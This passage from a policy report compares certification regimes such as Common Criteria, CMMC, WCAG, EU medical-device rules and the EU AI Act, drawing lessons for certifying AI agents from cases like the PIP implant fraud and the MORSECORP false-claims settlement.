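| Average severity of those vulnerabilities | −0.28 | Higher levels went with somewhat less severe flaws |

Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship between evaluation level and severity strong. That seems generous, because the squared correlation is about 0.08, which means the level accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in the products' severity rankings. The result also doesn't prove that deeper evaluation prevents serious flaws, since suppliers that pay for a high level may be more careful to begin with.

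The study also provides little evidence about the most demanding evaluations. The researchers left out smart cards, which hold many of the high-level certificates, because that industry rarely reports flaws to the public database. When they checked a sample of the software's matches by hand, 89% were correct.

More worryingly, about 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public when the matching product received its certificate. Some of these probably affected features outside the evaluated part of the product, but one supplier took three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public beforehand.

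The US scheme has dropped evaluation assurance levels (EALs). According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), European profiles specify assurance levels that customers can choose from, while US profiles set one minimum for both the requirements and the checking. The US approach makes products in the same category easier to compare, but a buyer who faces more capable attackers can't ask for a deeper evaluation under the scheme.

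Each WCAG level adds requirements to the one below. Version 2.2 has 31 items at Level A, 24 more at AA and 31 more at AAA. Some items also become stricter, so the minimum contrast for ordinary text rises from 4.5:1 at AA to 7:1 at AAA. The World Wide Web Consortium advises against requiring AAA for whole websites, because some content can't meet every AAA item. A top level that few can reach does no harm if buyers know it isn't meant as a general target.

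CMMC has three nested levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, Level 2 has 110 from NIST, and Level 3 adds 24 to protect against the most capable attackers. For Level 2, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement.

A contractor that scores at least 88 points can hold Level 2 conditionally while it fixes the remaining items, but almost every item worth more than one point must already be in place. A contractor missing 22 one-point items could therefore pass conditionally with 88 points, while one with 105 points would fail if the only item it lacked was worth five. The conditional status expires if the contractor does not finish the fixes within 180 days. Level 1 does not allow contractors to defer any items.

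AI schemes could copy this softer form of the all-or-nothing rule, but someone would have to decide which items are critical. NIST and the Defense Department had decades of attacks on computer networks to draw on when they made that decision, while the committee for an AI agent standard would have to rely more on guesswork.

### Who does the checking

Under the Common Criteria, the supplier chooses and pays an accredited laboratory, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. More than 30 countries recognise the results. AIUC-1 lacks the safeguard of such a review, since AIUC has a commercial interest in the certificates it issues.

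Profile-based evaluations don't guarantee a thorough test. Patel explains that evaluators search for publicly known flaws and try some attacks based on what they find, at the level of an attacker with basic skills. How much further they look depends on their curiosity and time. Researchers defeated one certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. Patel's account draws on one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and on published cases, so it illustrates how evaluations go wrong but not how often they do.

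CMMC was due to rely much more on outside assessors from 10 November 2026, when its second phase would have required them for many Level 2 contracts. On 13 July, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended that phase. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the department blames compliance costs for forcing innovative companies out of defence work. The security requirements remain, and contractors must still assess themselves, while government assessors examine a selected few.

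The suspension also covered existing contracts that already required an outside assessment. Under a memo described in Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, officials were to remove the requirement from tenders and modify existing contracts. A task force had 60 days to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures", as quoted in McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026).

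Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that a request for comments drew over 1,100 responses and that more than half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). Many of the responses came from contractors, who would have paid for the assessments. Davies also wanted the scheme to rely less on checks at a single point in time, which is a better argument for adding monitoring than for removing the assessor.

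In late October, the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in force on 9 December, when *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Florida assessment firm had sued, arguing that the Pentagon bypassed public rulemaking. The firm has an obvious financial interest, but the dispute also shows how quickly the evidence behind a claim such as "CMMC Level 2" can weaken while the checklist stays the same.

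WCAG has no official checkers, but anyone can scan a public web page. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, scans the home pages of a million popular websites every year.

| Year | Home pages with detected WCAG failures |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 97.8% |
| 2025 | 94.8% |
| 2026 | 95.9% |

*This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) attributes the small rise in 2026 to normal variation. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports a clearer rise in the average number of errors per page, from 51 to 56.1. Most of these websites don't claim to conform, so the figures don't measure how many claims are false.

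A scan covers only the items that software can judge, so it can prove that a page fails but not that it passes. WebAIM's report, quoted in *Resultados del estudio The WebAIM Million 2026* (2026), therefore gives the rate of full conformance at Levels A and AA as "certainly lower than 4.1%". AI buyers could use a similar public scan as a cheap way to catch simple faults by careless suppliers, as long as nobody treated a clean scan as proof of conformance.

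### An approved factory and a fraudulent implant

The worst failure among these regimes involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU* explains that PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and design documents rather than the implants themselves. The documents described an approved medical silicone, but PIP filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

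TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It never examined finished implants or the company's business records. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company wasn't buying enough approved silicone. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, which summarised its ruling in *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017).

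The court held that the law on medical devices gave a notified body no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. But once the body has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take steps to make sure that the manufacturer follows the law, as Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports.

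This rule is weak because a checker who never looks at the product is unlikely to find such evidence. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices closed much of the gap by requiring a notified body to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and either test a sample of devices or check them in production.

The AI Act doesn't go as far. A notified body must periodically audit the provider's quality system, but further tests of the AI system during those audits are optional. An AI company could commit a fraud like PIP's by having the notified body assess one model and then serving customers a cheaper one. The simplest defence would be for auditors to test the live service from an ordinary customer account without telling the company when.

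### What the claim has to state

A company that publishes a formal WCAG conformance claim has to include five things:

- the date
- the title, version and web address of the guidelines
- the level
- the pages covered
- the technologies that the pages rely on

This is much more informative than "certified to Level 2", although it doesn't include the checker's name. A website can also conform without publishing any claim.

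Under WCAG, if pages form a process, such as choosing, ordering and paying for a product, no page in it conforms unless they all do. A shop can't claim conformance for the rest of its checkout if blind customers can't use the payment page. The same rule in an AI scheme would stop a supplier from certifying a booking agent while leaving out the billing agent that completes each booking.

Common Criteria suppliers have more freedom to choose what evaluators test. Patel describes security targets that assign a function, such as checking passwords, to the customer's own systems, so evaluators assume it works instead of testing it. One such choice may be reasonable, but several can leave a certificate that covers little of what customers use.

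A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. This makes the certificate precise, but when the supplier releases a security fix, the customer may have to choose between installing it and running an uncertified version, or keeping the certified version with a known flaw. The scheme has a process for extending certificates to small updates, but it usually takes longer than attackers need to exploit the flaw.

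A customer who wants the certified configuration may still not have it. The setup instructions are often in a separate supplement that administrators never see, and some devices lose a setting after a restart. Patel suggests a command that reports whether the device is in its certified state. A similar command for AI agents could compare the agent's current model, instructions and tools with those on the certificate, and a buyer could run it every morning.

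A product can also inherit a flaw from a certified component. In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how some Infineon chips generated encryption keys. Janovsky and colleagues traced two products named in an early warning to two certified chips, then found more than 100 other certificates that referred to those chips. This search did not find Estonia's national identity card, which used a different certified chip with the same faulty software library.

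Two AI agents running on different models can share a weakness if they use the same open-source harness. A conformance claim that names only the model wouldn't help a buyer determine whether a newly discovered fault in the harness affects its agent.

### What a false claim costs

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, had contracts with the US Army and Air Force that required it to meet all of NIST's 110 requirements. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104 to the Defense Department. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142, but the company did not update the score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. The company admitted these facts, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

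The scale runs from 110 down to −203, so a score of 104 is six points below the maximum and −142 is 252 points below it. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* reports that the consultant found only 22% of the controls in place. MORSECORP also used an outside company to host its email without making sure the host met the required security standard, which is a failure of an inherited control.

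In March 2025, MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that make false claims for government money. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), it was the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to correct its own score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one. A supplier that pays for an outside check therefore takes on a duty to act on the result.

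The government caught MORSECORP through a whistleblower, not by checking scores. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies him as Kevin Berich, the company's head of security, who received $851,000 of the settlement. Large penalties can deter false claims only if someone is likely to report them. If a contractor could save $1 million by inventing its score and would pay $4.6 million if caught, lying would be profitable on average unless the chance of being caught exceeded about 22%. With outside assessments suspended, the department again depends heavily on whistleblowers.

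Most buyers of AI agents are private companies, which the False Claims Act doesn't protect. Consumer protection law is more relevant to them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against accessiBe, which sold a plug-in that it said could use AI to make any website conform to WCAG. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement that promised compliance "in 48 hours for only $490 per year".

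According to the FTC's complaint, accessiBe's plug-in failed to make basic parts of some sites accessible, such as menus, headings, tables and images. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had presented articles and reviews as independent without disclosing its links to the reviewers. The FTC's final order in 2025 required the company to pay $1 million. It also bars accessiBe from claiming that its automated products can make any website conform, or keep it conformant, unless it has evidence.

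Fredrikson reports that scores of companies using accessiBe were sued over inaccessible websites. A company that buys a supposedly compliant hiring tool could similarly be sued by rejected applicants, with only a claim against the supplier to recover its losses. Its contract should therefore repeat the conformance claim and specify who pays if that claim is false.

Responsibility for PIP's fraud was harder to settle. The EU court accepted that a notified body could be liable to patients but left the conditions to national law. Taylor Wessing warned that this could increase uncertainty because national courts apply different rules. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, while a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, also consider what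 the ruling means for private certification outside medicine. A person harmed by a certified AI system could face the same uncertainty, particularly if the supplier has gone out of business and only the certifier still has money.

### What AI schemes still lack

AI has few test methods as stable as WCAG's contrast formula. WebAIM can compare its 2019 and 2026 results because it has looked for much the same errors each year. Models can learn the questions in a published AI test, so scheme owners have to replace them while keeping the difficulty constant, as examination boards do. One way to keep it constant is to test the same models on some old and new questions before retiring the old ones.

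AI schemes also lack the failure data that made sec-certs possible. Security researchers report flaws to a shared database that records the product, version and severity, and the Common Criteria publish a list of every certified product. No comparable record links AI incidents to certified versions of agents. A scheme owner could start one by requiring suppliers to report serious incidents under the certificate number.

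It would take a while to learn from incident data whether certified agents are safer. If 10% of uncertified agents and 5% of certified ones had a serious incident each year, a researcher would need about 430 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A scheme with 50 customers is still too small to show whether its certificate predicts fewer incidents, however good its auditors are.

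AI schemes also have not settled what they assess. Common Criteria evaluators assess one version of a product in one configuration, WCAG testers assess pages, and CMMC assessors examine the systems that hold government information. An AI certificate may cover a company, a model, or an agent with its instructions and tools. Buyers will compare these certificates anyway, because suppliers display them in the same place on their websites. The deployed agent usually matters most to a buyer, but it also changes most often, so a scheme that certifies it needs a faster way to approve updates than Common Criteria has.

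AI testers have some advantages over testers of physical products. Cutting open an implant destroys it and shows only what is in that one, whereas a tester can run an exact copy of an agent thousands of times overnight. A supplier can also easily log everything the agent does. If suppliers give auditors the copies and the logs, AI schemes could realistically catch up with the older regimes in less time than those regimes took to develop.

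The table compares the rules of the seven regimes. Its entries for the AI Act describe high-risk systems, for which the duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

| Regime | How items are written | How tiers work | Who checks | What the claim must state | What a false claim costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Security functions chosen in a profile or target, often with set tests | Seven levels of checking, which the US scheme has dropped | An accredited laboratory, reviewed by a national authority | Product version, configuration and security target | Loss of the certificate and of sales that depend on it |
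| CMMC | NIST security requirements, with points for each at Level 2 | Three nested levels, with a 180-day conditional pass at Levels 2 and 3 | Mostly the contractor while outside assessment is suspended | Level, score and systems covered, affirmed by a senior official | Up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties |
| WCAG | True-or-false statements about web content | Three nested levels | Anyone, usually the website's owner | Date, version, level, pages and technologies | Lawsuits, or an FTC order if the claim misleads buyers |
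| EU medical devices | Broad legal requirements, with detail in standards | Risk classes, which determine the checking | The maker for most low-risk devices, otherwise a notified body | Device, maker, law and any notified body | Prosecution, loss of the right to sell, and damages under national law |
| AIUC-1 | A mixture of documents, processes and attack tests | No levels, but some items are optional | An audit firm accredited by AIUC, using AIUC's tests | The certified agent, within a scope the supplier chooses | Loss of the certificate, and claims under ordinary contract or consumer law |
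| AISVS | Instructions that begin "Verify that" | Three levels, probably nested | Anyone, since OWASP certifies nobody | No enforced list, though OWASP recommends citing the version | No penalty from OWASP, only claims under ordinary law |
| EU AI Act | Broad legal requirements, with most standards still missing | Risk categories, which determine the duties and the checking | The provider or a notified body | System, provider, law, any standards applied and any notified body | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking a provider's duties |
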